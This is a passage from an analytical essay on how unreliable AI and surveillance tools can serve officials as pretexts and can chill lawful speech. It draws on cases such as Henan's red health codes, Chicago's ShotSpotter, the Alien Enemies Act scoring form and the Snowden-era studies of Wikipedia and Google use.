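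Courts have pushed the agencies to make some concessions. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the redress process for the No Fly List was unconstitutional, and in 2015 the government began confirming to US persons that they were on the list. Before then, it would not confirm this to anyone. Travellers whom officers confuse with a listed person can now get a number to enter when they book, which should prevent the same mistake from happening again. But in 2021 a federal appeals court held that the delays and searches people on the wider watchlist faced at airports and borders were not serious enough to require more procedure than the government already offered.

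Outside supervision has weakened. Days after the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its watchlist report, President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to make formal decisions. In *Surveillance Without Scrutiny*, Nojeim (2025) describes the removals as part of a purge.

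## AI output as a pretext

Watchlist officials tolerate mistakes, but presumably most of them want to find real terrorists. Tanvir and his fellow plaintiffs said that FBI agents had put them on a watchlist for refusing to become informants, without caring whether the label was true. A deployer with this attitude wants an output it can cite, whether or not it is correct. The first premise behind discounting for unreliability, that the deployer wants correct outputs, therefore fails.

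### A test for pretext

A pretext is a reason someone gives for an action they had already decided on for another reason. An AI output is a pretext if the deployer would have acted the same way given a different output.

Suppose tenant-screening software wrongly reports that an applicant was once evicted, and three landlords reject her. The first makes an honest error: he believes the report and would accept her if she proved it wrong. The second knows the software is often wrong but rejects everyone it flags, because he has 300 other applicants. He is indifferent to errors, but he would have considered her if the software had cleared her. Only the third uses the report as a pretext. He does not want tenants of her religion and would have rejected her whatever the software reported, but he cites the eviction because the law forbids his real reason.

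Testing whether the deployer would have acted the same way without the AI output can mislead when the deployer has plenty of other evidence. A detective with fingerprints and a confession would make the arrest without a face match, but the match is not a pretext, because a pretext also requires a concealed motive and the detective has none.

A tool can also make an action possible without being the reason for it. The third landlord may fear a discrimination lawsuit and be unwilling to reject the applicant without a documented reason. If the eviction search finds nothing, he can try a credit check and then a social media scan. He would want to reject her whatever the results, but if none of them gave him a reason he could cite, he might have to rent her the flat.

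Outsiders can rarely observe what a deployer would have done with a different output, but they can compare how the deployer treated different people. A landlord might say he rejected an applicant because screening software flagged her. If he also rejected applicants of her religion whom the software had cleared, and accepted applicants of other religions whom it had flagged, the flag was probably not his reason.

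### Why errors can help

Somebody who wants grounds for acting against a particular innocent person needs the tool to be wrong about that person. Suppose the tool looks for *k* independent signs of wrongdoing, and each one appears wrongly in an innocent person with probability *q*. The chance that none appears is (1 − *q*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*.

If a tool checks an innocent person for 20 signs, and each sign is independently wrong 5% of the time, the chance that at least one wrongly flags that person is 64%. The table applies the formula to the case of an official who uses this tool to find grounds against 50 innocent critics.

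| Error rate of each sign (*q*) | Chance of at least one hit | Critics with at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 1 |
| 1% | 18% | 9 |
| 5% | 64% | 32 |
| 20% | 99% | 49 |

An accurate tool would be nearly useless to this official. The formula also applies when the official repeats a single test on new material, such as a month of new messages. It doesn't apply to repeats on the same file, which would usually give the same answer. If the signs tend to be wrong about the same people, fewer people will have at least one hit than the table suggests.

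An unreliable output can also be hard to refute. Angela Lipps could disprove the accusation against her because it was about a specific place and date. A person whom software rates as "high risk" has no such claim to disprove, since even a history of good behaviour is compatible with a 30% chance of future violence.

If someone exposes the accusation as false, the official can blame the software. That excuse is more believable when the tool is known to make mistakes, and it shifts attention from the official's motives to the software's errors.

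Output from a tool with a terrible reputation is a poor pretext, because a judge, employer or newspaper will not accept it. The most useful tool for a pretext is one that people trust more than its accuracy justifies. Making a tool more accurate can therefore reduce the number of false outputs that could serve as pretexts but make each one more convincing.

### Red codes for bank customers

In April 2022, several small rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan stopped letting customers withdraw their money. Hundreds of depositors travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand it back. At the time, China used health codes on people's phones to control COVID-19. People with a green code could enter public places, while those with a red code, which marked a possible infection, had to quarantine and couldn't use public transport. According to Reuters' *Chinese officials punished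 for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022), depositors complained that their codes abruptly turned from green to red when they set out to protest.

The city's disciplinary authorities confirmed that the codes had nothing to do with the epidemic. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, they found that Feng Xianbin, a department head at Zhengzhou's epidemic control centre, and his deputy had decided to give the customers red codes. Two other officials and a manager at a city data company carried out the decision. Of the 1,317 customers affected, 446 had arrived in Henan and scanned a code there, and the other 871 were outside the province.

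The Henan case meets the test for pretext more clearly than any other case here, because the officials chose the people first and then changed the output to match. Phoebe Zhang of the South China Morning Post described the officials as being in charge of "social control" in the city's COVID-19 task force.

A perfectly accurate health code would have served the officials just as well, since they overrode it. They needed a code that controlled access to trains and buildings and that guards would obey without question. Errors may still have helped them conceal the misuse. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) notes that ordinary use of the codes also put people in quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. One traveller with an unexplained red code would therefore have attracted little notice, but more than a thousand customers of the same few banks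 did, especially as most of them were nowhere near Henan.

Feng lost his posts, his deputy was demoted, and the other three received formal demerits. These penalties were real but mild for confining people on false medical grounds. The investigators were part of the same political system, and they named nobody above Feng. Sixth Tone found a month later that red codes were still appearing on depositors' phones.

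### Gunshot alerts as grounds for a stop

Police in Chicago have cited the output of an error-prone system to justify stopping people, though their motives are much less clear than those of the officials in Henan. The system, ShotSpotter, uses microphones around a neighbourhood to pick up sounds like gunfire. It estimates where each sound came from by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. A company employee then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police.

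The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. Excluding the 8,346 alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share to 10.9%.

The other alerts were not necessarily false. A shooter may leave before the police arrive, and officers may miss the shell casings. SoundThinking, the company that sells ShotSpotter, correctly points out in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector general audited how police used the tool, not how well it detects gunfire, and that the audit relied on incomplete data. The 9.1% is best read as the share of alerts that led police to documented evidence, which is also what matters to anyone police stop because of an alert.

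The inspector general could match only 1,056 of the alerts (2.1%) to stop reports, which covered 1,740 people. Officers recovered at least one gun after 152 of those alerts.

Another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert. The inspector general read a sample of 72 and found 10 in which officers cited the number of alerts in the area, rather than a particular alert, as part of their reason for stopping or searching somebody. If the same share held for all 1,366 reports, there would have been about 190 such stops in 17 months. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and gave every district the same weight.

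US law gives officers a reason to cite an area's past gunshot alerts. They need reasonable suspicion of a crime to stop someone, and the Supreme Court has held that being in a high-crime area is not enough by itself but can count along with other facts. A history of alerts makes an area look dangerous, and a car backfiring can add to that history as much as a gunshot if the company's reviewer mistakes the sound for one. Only 12 of Chicago's 22 police districts had the microphones, so officers in the other 10 could not cite alerts however much shooting there was.

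In one of the reports, a man crossing the street gave the officers the middle finger and shouted obscenities at them. They then noticed something heavy in his hoodie pocket. They wrote that they reasonably believed it might be a gun "due to many Shot Spotter alerts and gang activity" nearby. They patted him down and found no weapon. They then searched his bag with his permission, found what they took to be cannabis in a sealed container, and let him go.

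Insulting the police is not a lawful reason for a stop, so officers who were angry with this man would have needed another reason. But they may also have feared the object in his pocket. The test would be whether they would have left him alone on a street with few alerts, which is impossible to tell from one report. In another of the ten reports, officers saw a man grab his waistband and run, chased him, and recovered a loaded pistol he had thrown onto a roof. The alerts were hardly a pretext there, because the officers had good reason to suspect him without them.

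The inspector general concluded that frequent alerts had changed how some officers saw the people in an area, but did not accuse anyone of inventing reasons. Many of those officers were probably sincere, since a place with many alerts may well have more shootings even if most individual alerts lead nowhere. However, an insincere officer would give the same written reason as a sincere one, which makes the alerts useful as a pretext.

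### Points for tattoos

In March 2025 President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, against Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. Officers could then remove Venezuelans from the United States as gang members, and they used a form to decide who was a member. Officers completed the form by hand, without AI, but it is relevant because it adds up weak signals and compares the total with a threshold, as a simple program would.

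The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) includes the form, which has 20 indicators in six categories.

| Indicator | Points |
|---|---|
| Conviction under a gang law for activity related to Tren de Aragua | 10 |
| Telling an officer that one is a member or associate | 10 |
| A police or intelligence report naming the person as a member | 4 |
| Tattoos showing membership or loyalty | 4 |
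| Logos, drawings or clothing known to show allegiance | 4 |
| Appearing in group photos with two or more known members | 2 |
| Living with known members | 2 |

Officers were to treat anyone with 8 points or more as a member. For anyone with 6 or 7 points, they had to consult a supervisor and a government lawyer before deciding whether the person was a member. People with 5 or fewer were to go through ordinary immigration proceedings. If all the points came from symbols and associations, such as tattoos and photographs, officers had to consult the supervisor and lawyer even when the total was 8 or more. A supervisor had to approve every finding of membership.

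A threshold of 8 points is a much better safeguard than acting on a single hit. If the three indicators worth 10 points are never wrong, and each of the other 17 independently misfires on 5% of innocent people, then about 58% of innocent people would have at least one hit, about 22% would reach 6 points, and about 10% would reach 8. The real error rates are unknown. Some indicators are also likely to occur together, since people who share a flat appear in each other's photographs, and that makes high scores more common.

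The tattoo indicator may not have been evidence of gang membership at all. According to Law&Crime, lawyers for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) cited experts on the gang who said it had never used tattoos or hand signs to show membership. If they are right, tattoos would be no more common among members than among other Venezuelans. A man with a tattoo unrelated to the gang and one mistaken police report would still reach 8 points.

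According to a footnote on the form, a score of 5 or less "is not a finding that an alien is not an Alien Enemy". Officers could return to the case if new information appeared. Although police often keep an open mind about a suspect in this way, here it meant that officers could use the score to condemn somebody but not to clear them.

The March guidance also ruled out any hearing, appeal or judicial review. On March 15, 2025, less than two hours after the White House published the proclamation, the government flew 252 Venezuelan men out of the country, and El Salvador put them in the CECOT prison. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), written by Judge James Boasberg that December, records that the men had no advance notice of the basis for their removal and did not know that they could challenge it. Officers had begun interviewing detainees about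 gang membership earlier in March, but the guidance was dated March 14, so it is unclear whether officers used the scores to choose the men or filled in the forms after choosing them.

The government maintains that it chose the men with care. In a sworn statement two days after the flights, ICE official Robert L. Cerna wrote that staff had "carefully vetted each individual alien" and had not relied on tattoos, hand gestures or social media posts alone (*Declaration of Robert L. Cerna*, 2025). He listed men with arrests, charges or convictions for serious crimes, including one wanted in Chile for a kidnapping involving the gang. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that officials used "a litany of criteria" (Connecticut Public, 2025).

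Cerna conceded that many of the men had no criminal record in the United States, and attributed this to their short time in the country. He then argued that the lack of specific information about each man "actually highlights the risk they pose", because it showed that they were terrorists about whom the government knew too little. This reasoning makes any evidence count against the accused, since it treats both a criminal record and the absence of one as signs of danger.

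In June 2025, Boasberg wrote in *JGG PI and Class Decision on CECOT and Crim Custody Subclasses* (2025) that the government might be right about the men, but that there was "simply no way to know for sure", since none of them had had a chance to answer the accusations. He also cited significant evidence that many had no connection to the gang and were in prison on "flimsy, even frivolous, accusations". El Salvador released all 252 men to Venezuela in a prisoner exchange in July, and an appeals court later set aside his June order.

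In December Boasberg ruled that the government had denied due process to the 137 men it had removed solely under the Act. They had asked for a chance to contest the gang label, and he did not decide whether any of them belonged to the gang. He later ordered the government to arrange for some of them to return. *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants deported* (Kunzelman, 2026) reports that two of the three judges who heard the government's appeal in September 2026 seemed sceptical that the men had a right to come back.

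Other cases give some reason to suspect that the gang label was a pretext, because the removals in them did not depend on it. The other 115 men on the flights were not removed solely under the Alien Enemies Act, but they ended up in the same prison. ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026) reported that, in a separate Texas lawsuit, the full Fifth Circuit appeals court dismissed three Venezuelans' challenge to the Act in August 2026 because the government had already deported them. Law360's *Full 5th Circ. Moots Challenge Of Trump's Use Of Enemies Act* adds that the government deported them without invoking the Act.

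But deporting someone who has no right to stay is different from sending him to a foreign prison, and the 115 may also have been gang suspects. Nothing in the rulings shows that officials knew the accusations were false. Indifference explains the record at least as well, because officials who wrongly sent a man to El Salvador faced no penalty and had made sure he could not object. The government said it hurried because gang members would recruit other detainees if they stayed in custody.

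The Department of Justice amended the guidance in April 2025, after the Supreme Court ruled that the men could bring their claims as habeas corpus petitions, which ask a judge to review a detention. The amended guidance required officers to give people a reasonable time to file a petition, but the form kept its 8-point threshold. The hearing helped an innocent man with a tattoo far more than better indicators would have.

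### A warning about brain decoders

Scientists have raised the same concern about a technology that hardly anyone could misuse yet. *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel and colleagues, 2023) describes a decoder that turns brain scans into text. Volunteers listened to stories while a scanner tracked blood flow in their brains. The researchers used the scans to train a model that predicts how a person's brain will respond to a given phrase.

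To decode a new scan, the program uses a language model to propose possible next words. The trained model then predicts the brain response to each version, and the program keeps the versions whose predicted responses best match the scan. The result usually captures the gist of what the person heard but not the exact words.

The decoder worked badly without the person's cooperation. When the researchers trained it on other people's scans, it did barely better than chance, and volunteers could defeat it by doing sums or telling themselves a different story. Tang and colleagues still warned that even inaccurate predictions "could be intentionally misinterpreted for malicious purposes".

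The design of the decoder makes the warning more plausible. Because a language model proposes the words, the output will be fairly fluent even if the scan contains no usable information. An interrogator who scanned an unwilling prisoner would still get sentences, and could choose the ones that sounded incriminating.

This danger is remote for now, partly because an unscrupulous interrogator has easier ways to get a false confession from a prisoner. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre also pointed out that the study had only three participants, that each spent 16 hours listening to stories in the scanner, and that the output was still not always accurate.

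Decoding has since moved beyond heard speech. *Mind captioning* describes a method that generates written descriptions of videos people are watching or recalling. The paper presents the method as "an interpretive interface rather than a literal reconstruction of mental content", and the method has not yet been tested on spontaneous thoughts such as daydreams. Someone presenting the generated text to a court could easily leave out these caveats.

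The risk depends on which brain signals a decoder reads. In *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, Sankaran and Chiong distinguish decoders that read the brain's commands to the speech muscles from those that read meaning. The commands are weak unless a person is trying to speak, so a decoder that reads them can restore speech to a paralysed patient while revealing little else. A decoder that reads meaning lacks this protection. A reply, *Promises but Also Perils*, accepts the distinction but adds that a method developed for patients may later have other uses.

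A pretext might not require decoding any thoughts. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* describes consumer headbands that infer how focused the wearer is, and monitors that check whether workers are alert. An employer who wanted an excuse to dismiss a union organiser could cite a low focus score, which would be much more practical than using a brain scanner, and the organiser could hardly prove that she had been concentrating.

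### Would a coin do as well?

One view is that AI does not make pretexts more dangerous, so an assessor can ignore them. If accuracy does not matter to a dishonest official, a coin toss or a paid informer should work as well as an AI system, and rulers found grounds for persecuting people long before computers existed.

It is right to ask how much harm the deployer could do without the tool. But the objection depends on grounds for action being interchangeable, and the history of the ADE 651, a fake bomb detector, suggests they are not. The device was a plastic handle with an antenna that swung freely on a hinge. It had no power source or working parts, and its design came from a novelty golf-ball finder that sold for about $20. James McCormick, a British businessman, sold it to governments as an explosives detector.

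The New York Times reported in 2009 that Iraq had bought more than 1,500 of the devices for $16,500 to $60,000 each. Two of the newspaper's employees drove with two rifles in their car through nine checkpoints that used the device, and no guard found the rifles. The general in charge of Iraq's bomb squads told the newspaper that he did not care whether the device was magic or science, as long as it found bombs. A British court convicted McCormick of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to ten years in prison. Some Iraqi checkpoints kept using the device until 2016, when the prime minister ordered its withdrawal after a bombing in Baghdad killed about 300 people.

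The ADE 651 bomb detector performed no better than chance, but governments paid $16,500 for it and let soldiers use it at checkpoints because it looked like technology, which gave it authority. Bribery also helped to sell it, and many of the guards probably believed in it, so the Iraqi purchases were not mainly a pretext. But a guard could easily have used the device as a pretext for singling out a car, because a slight tilt of the hand makes the antenna swing towards it. In southern Thailand, soldiers used a similar device, the GT200, to pick out suspected insurgents. When the Thai government tested the GT200 in 2010, it found the explosive in 4 of 20 trials, while guessing among the four boxes would have found it in about 5.

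The ADE 651 partly supports the objection, since it shows that a deployer can get this much authority from a plastic handle, without AI. But AI can extend that authority to more people and over greater distances. A guard has to point the antenna at one car at a time, whereas the officials in Zhengzhou could use health codes to restrict 871 people outside the province, each of whom police would otherwise have had to find.

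Informers can also work at scale, as Stalin's police showed, but somebody has to recruit, manage and reward them. If an officer needs two hours to write a plausible false report, ten thousand reports would take ten officers about a year. Software that scores people from existing records could flag ten thousand people in an afternoon, without any officer having to agree to lie.

That last point affects how easily the deployer can deny what happened. An informer can change sides and testify. The Los Angeles officers accused of inventing gang admissions had to write the false entries themselves, and prosecutors charged them. In Henan, five people had to alter the codes, and investigators identified all five. But an official who runs an unreliable system and acts only on the errors that suit him has not falsified anything. Each flag is a real output, so an auditor who checks the records will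 find them in order. To catch him, the auditor would have to compare the flags he acted on with those he ignored.

The objection therefore holds in some settings. A ruler who can imprison people without giving a reason gains little from a machine that supplies one, though he may still value its speed. The tool also adds little if the people the deployer must convince do not trust it, or if he has so few targets that he can easily invent grounds himself. Sometimes an equally good excuse is already available. In another of the Chicago reports, officers patrolling an area "known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications" approached a man in a parked car, patted him down and found no weapon. The car was more than 12 inches from the kerb, a parking violation that would have given them a reason to approach him even without the gunshot detection system.

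## Chilling effects of surveillance that makes mistakes

An official who wants a pretext needs a system to produce an output about his target, but surveillance can also harm people it never flags. A student who stays away from a lawful protest because she fears the cameras loses the chance to take part, even though the system has no record of her, accurate or not. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful conduct because they fear being watched, flagged or punished. Chilling effects contradict the premise that a system harms people only through correct outputs. An assessor who counted everyone flagged, rightly or wrongly, would still leave this student out.

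The economics of deterrence suggests that errors in surveillance often make people less inclined to keep quiet, even though nobody is safe from a system that makes mistakes.

### Why random punishment silences nobody

Suppose a flag leads to a penalty that costs the flagged person *S*. Let *q*₁ be her chance of being flagged if she speaks out, *q*₀ her chance if she stays silent, and *B* what speaking is worth to her. On average she gets *B* − *q*₁*S* by speaking and loses *q*₀*S* by staying silent, so she will speak if

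*B* > *S*(*q*₁ − *q*₀).

The right-hand side is her incentive to stay silent. If the system flags people at random, *q*₁ equals *q*₀ and the incentive is zero, because silence would not protect her. This is true however harsh the penalty is and however much she fears it.

Ivan Png argued in 1986 that convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence just as acquitting a guilty one does, because it reduces the advantage of obeying the law. If speeding drivers have a 60% chance of a $1,000 fine and careful drivers have a 10% chance, driving carefully saves $500 on average. If the police start fining 40% of careful drivers, the saving falls to $200, even though more people are fined. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell used the same reasoning in 1994 to explain why accurate courts are valuable. A government that wants to silence people therefore has a reason to want a system that can distinguish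 those who speak out from those who don't, which supports discounting the harm expected from unreliable systems.

However, the formula does not contain the base rate. The screening system flagged 99% of targets and only 1% of everyone else, but about 99% of its flags were wrong because only 100 of the million people were targets. The difference between those two flag rates is nearly the largest possible, so the system would deter very strongly. Low precision is therefore poor evidence that a system will not frighten the people it is meant to find.

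Flags that are random in one respect may be predictable in another. If police search every tenth passenger at a railway station, people have a reason to avoid the station, though not to change their political opinions.

In 1986, Richard Craswell and John Calfee examined how people behave when they don't know exactly what the law forbids. Someone unsure of the legal limit can reduce her risk of punishment by staying well within it, so uncertainty can make people give up legal conduct. It can also encourage people to break the law, because those who do have some chance of getting away with it. Which effect is larger depends on how much each additional bit of caution reduces the risk of punishment. A foreign student who doesn't know which remarks about a war could cost her a visa may decide not to discuss the war at all.

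### Wrong about terrorists, right about protesters

A surveillance system can be bad at detecting its stated target and still respond strongly to lawful conduct. Suppose a city of a million people contains 100 terrorists, 20 of whom go to protests. The police use software meant to find the terrorists, but it responds mostly to protest attendance. It flags 4% of people who attend protests and 0.1% of everyone else, and within each group it flags terrorists at the same rate as other people.

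| | People | People flagged | Terrorists flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend protests | 50,000 | 2,000 | 0.8 |
| Do not attend | 950,000 | 950 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,950 | 0.88 |

The software flags 2,950 people to find, on average, less than one terrorist. But attending a protest raises a person's chance of being flagged from 0.1% to 4%. If a flag costs someone $50,000 in lost work and legal fees, attending has an expected cost of $50,000 × (0.04 − 0.001), or $1,950, which is more than a protest is worth to most people.

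If the software flagged the same number of people at random, everybody would have a 0.295% chance of being flagged and would lose about $148 on average. The penalties would do the same total harm, but they would have no chilling effect on protest, because staying at home would not lower anybody's chance of being flagged.

Improving the software could weaken or strengthen the chilling effect, depending on what is improved. If engineers made it better at finding terrorists by having it ignore protests, the chilling effect would disappear. If they made it better at recognising faces in a crowd, so that it flagged 40% of protesters, the incentive to stay at home would rise to $19,950 and the software would be no more useful against terrorism. The software's accuracy at finding terrorists is not enough to tell these two changes apart.

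The incentive to stay at home also depends on how many people protest. Suppose the police can handle only 2,000 cases from protests, whatever the turnout. If half of the 50,000 stay at home, those who still go have an 8% chance of being flagged, and the incentive doubles to about $3,950. If 500,000 people turn up, the chance falls to 0.4% and the incentive to $150. Fear can therefore grow as people stay away, leading more to do the same, but it can fade quickly if turnout rises.

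### The polygraph

People rarely know their real chance of being flagged, so they act on what they believe it to be. A protester who thinks her chance is 20% has a $9,950 incentive to stay home, even if the true chance is 4% or the cameras are switched off. A protester who has never heard of the software has no such incentive.

The polygraph, or lie detector, is an older example of a machine whose effect depends on people believing it works. It records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. In July 1971, after a newspaper published secret details of the US position in arms talks with the Soviet Union, President Richard Nixon wanted to test large numbers of officials. He said on tape that he knew nothing about polygraphs or how accurate they were, but that "they'll scare the hell out of people".

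The US National Research Council's review, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), found that polygraph tests about a specific incident could distinguish lies from truth at rates well above chance but well below perfection, at least in people who had not learned to beat them. It considered polygraph tests too inaccurate to rely on for screening employees at federal agencies. In its example of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees, even though the example assumed a more accurate test than the evidence on screening supported.

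Only about 0.5% of the people who failed that test would be spies. But a spy would have an 80% chance of failing, compared with 16% for an innocent employee, and that 64-point difference might well discourage an official from spying. The council accepted that polygraphs could deter people and draw out confessions, but noted that these benefits depend on what people believe about the test. It also warned that agencies that trusted the test too much could relax their other precautions.

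Psychologists have shown that a machine that doesn't work can change what people say if they believe in it. In "bogus pipeline" experiments, researchers connect volunteers to a fake device that supposedly reveals their true attitudes. Volunteers who believe in the device tend to admit to embarrassing opinions and behaviour more often than those who only fill in a questionnaire. These experiments test honesty in a laboratory, where little is at stake, but they support Nixon's guess that a machine can influence people without being accurate.

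### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The documents showed that the agency collected data from large internet companies through a programme called PRISM. The surveillance had been going on for years, so a sudden change in people's behaviour after the leaks would be a response to the news.

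In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) looked for such a change in how often people read 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The subjects came from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles received more than 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them.

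Views fell immediately by about 995,000 a month, more than 30% of the May 2013 total. The article on Hamas distorted the figures because its traffic soared during two wars in Gaza. Without that article, the fall was just under 25%. Overall traffic to English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% that month, so the leaks could account for roughly 10 percentage points of the fall.

Penney then compared the 30 articles most likely to raise privacy concerns with articles on domestic security agencies, which readers had less reason to consider suspicious. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26% and views of the agency articles by 19%, though the second fall was not statistically significant. After Penney corrected for each month's traffic resembling the previous month's, the falls were 25% and 7%. The correction makes the contrast much clearer, but the large change also shows that the size of the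 effect depends heavily on the method.

The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. With all 48 articles included, readership resumed its slow growth after the initial fall. Without the Hamas article, readership went from gaining about 41,000 views a month to losing about 26,000. There was a good reason to exclude that article, but the case for a lasting effect depends heavily on excluding it.

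The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors, praised the study's care but noted that it counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. The shift to phones could explain part of the long decline, but it is less likely to explain a sudden fall in one month, or why sensitive articles lost more readers than others. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the leaks, which would make the later fall look larger.

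*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) tracked Google searches for 282 terms during 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Some terms came from the same government list, some were personally embarrassing, and others were popular searches included for comparison. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get somebody into trouble with the US government. After the leaks, Google's index of search volume fell by roughly 10% for the terms that raters thought most likely to cause trouble.

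This estimate changed between versions of the study. Penney puts the fall at 5%. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat about an earlier version, described a "small but definite change" in the United States but not in other countries. It called a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words a wild exaggeration. The 2015 version also found effects abroad.

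Google's index also measures only relative popularity, so Marthews and Tucker could not calculate how many searches people gave up. Some people may have switched to a more private search engine instead. At the end of 2013 the best-known one, DuckDuckGo, had only 0.4% as much traffic as Google, but people making sensitive searches were probably more likely than others to switch.

Neither study shows that the NSA punished anyone for reading encyclopedia articles. The true difference between *q*₁ and *q*₀ was presumably close to zero for most readers, and the government's list of search terms included innocent words such as "agriculture". If the leaks caused the falls, readers' fear of the surveillance mattered more than its accuracy.

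An average fall of 10% could come from a larger effect on a minority of readers. If a fifth of readers were worried and half of those stopped reading, total traffic would fall by 10%. Neither data set identifies individual readers, so neither can show whether this happened.

### What people say about being watched

Experiments can isolate the effect of surveillance better than traffic data can. In 2016 Elizabeth Stoycheff published an online experiment with 255 participants, some of whom saw a reminder that the NSA monitors internet activity. The participants then read an invented Facebook post about US air strikes against Islamic State and said whether they would comment on it or share it. Among participants who thought most people disagreed with them, those who believed they were being watched were generally less willing to speak. This effect was stronger among people who considered the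 surveillance justified.

Participants in such an experiment say what they would do, and they risk nothing by answering. Survey respondents may forget why they changed their behaviour or want to make a political point. Marthews and Tucker cite a November 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN, in which 28% of the members who responded said they had censored themselves because of the leaks. Writers who cared about surveillance were probably more likely to respond.

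Some surveys suggest that the chilling effect is modest. In *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, Keller reports a survey in which 77.2% of Muslim Americans knew no other Muslim who had changed their behaviour online. Muslims had more reason than most Americans to expect government attention, so this suggests that surveillance doesn't silence everyone who might be a target. But the survey may understate the effect, because people who become more careful may not tell their friends.

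Daragh Murray, Pete Fussey and colleagues interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe, where critics of the government face more serious dangers than most American internet users do. Interviewees said they censored themselves and became wary of contact with others, often without knowing whether anyone was watching them. Interviews like these cannot measure how common this behaviour is, but they reveal losses that don't show up in traffic data, such as a meeting that nobody organises because people no longer trust one another.

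None of these studies varied how accurate people thought the surveillance was. They are evidence that people change their behaviour when they believe someone may be watching, but they cannot show how much a published error rate of 10% or 90% would weaken the effect.

### AAUP v. Rubio

A recent court case provides evidence about people with much more to lose than an anonymous Wikipedia reader. In March 2025 the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association sued the US government over its arrests of foreign students and academics who had supported Palestinians. They sued on behalf of members who had not been arrested but had stopped speaking out because they feared they would be.

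After a nine-day trial, William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, ruled for the associations in *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025). He found that the secretaries of state and homeland security meant "to target a few for speaking out" in support of Palestinians and deport them publicly, to frighten others into silence. He also found that they did not immediately intend to deport every noncitizen who held those views. He held that targeting people in this way violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

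The stated targets were people who supported terrorism or took part in antisemitic harassment. According to Young, a team of analysts went through more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. The analysts wrote reports on fewer than 5% of these people, concentrating on those who had taken part in protests. Once a name was on the list, Young wrote, any online mention of the person's pro-Palestinian activities seemed enough to put them at risk. Senior officials then approved nearly every name they received.

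Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University, helped write an opinion article criticising the university's response to student resolutions on Israel. According to AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026), State Department officials recommended revoking her visa in a memo, while acknowledging that they had no evidence of antisemitic activity or public support for a terrorist organisation. John Armstrong, the senior official who handled the case, wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the revocation.

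On the evidence in that memo, Öztürk was a false positive for support of terrorism. But the process had correctly identified her as someone who had publicly criticised her university over Israel. The second fact mattered more to a foreign academic considering whether to write a similar article, because not supporting terrorism would be no protection if officials were acting on the article itself.

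The judge believed several academics who testified about what they had given up. Nadje Al-Ali, a professor of Middle East studies at Brown University and a permanent US resident, stopped signing open letters and attending protests, changed her travel plans, abandoned research projects on Palestinians, and turned down a public leadership role. Megan Hyska and Bernhard Nickel, also professors, gave up some public writing and stopped attending protests.

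The uncertainty that Craswell and Calfee studied was severe here. Young wrote that the associations' noncitizen members knew it might be "gravely dangerous" to say certain things, but nobody had told them exactly which. AAUP adds that Armstrong, the official making the decisions, received no formal guidance on what counted as antisemitism or support for terrorism, and regarded calls for divestment from Israel as possible grounds for deportation. An academic could reasonably respond by avoiding the subject altogether.

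The evidence of a wider effect is less precise. The Middle East Studies Association expected to end the year with about 10% fewer members than it had planned for, and the professors' association reported that many noncitizens had left. Both organisations were suing the government, and membership can fall for other reasons. The individual testimony is stronger because the government could cross-examine the witnesses, but the associations chose those witnesses, who cannot represent all foreign academics.

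Automated screening played little part in the selection process that the judge described. In March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review students' social media accounts. A department cable titled "Catch and Revoke", issued the previous month, told consular officers to monitor visa holders through government law enforcement systems. But human analysts went through the Canary Mission names and wrote the reports, and they were taken from other intelligence work because the task was so large. The case is therefore evidence about how people react to poorly founded accusations, whoever makes them, and not about the error rate of an AI system.

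Government witnesses denied any policy of deporting people for their opinions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that a visa was a privilege and that the decisions were about how people's conduct affected the United States. On appeal, the government calls the academics' fears subjective and unreasonable, and points out that it has not targeted the members in question. It also argues that a ruling could not remove their fear, because the immigration laws the government relied on would remain in force.

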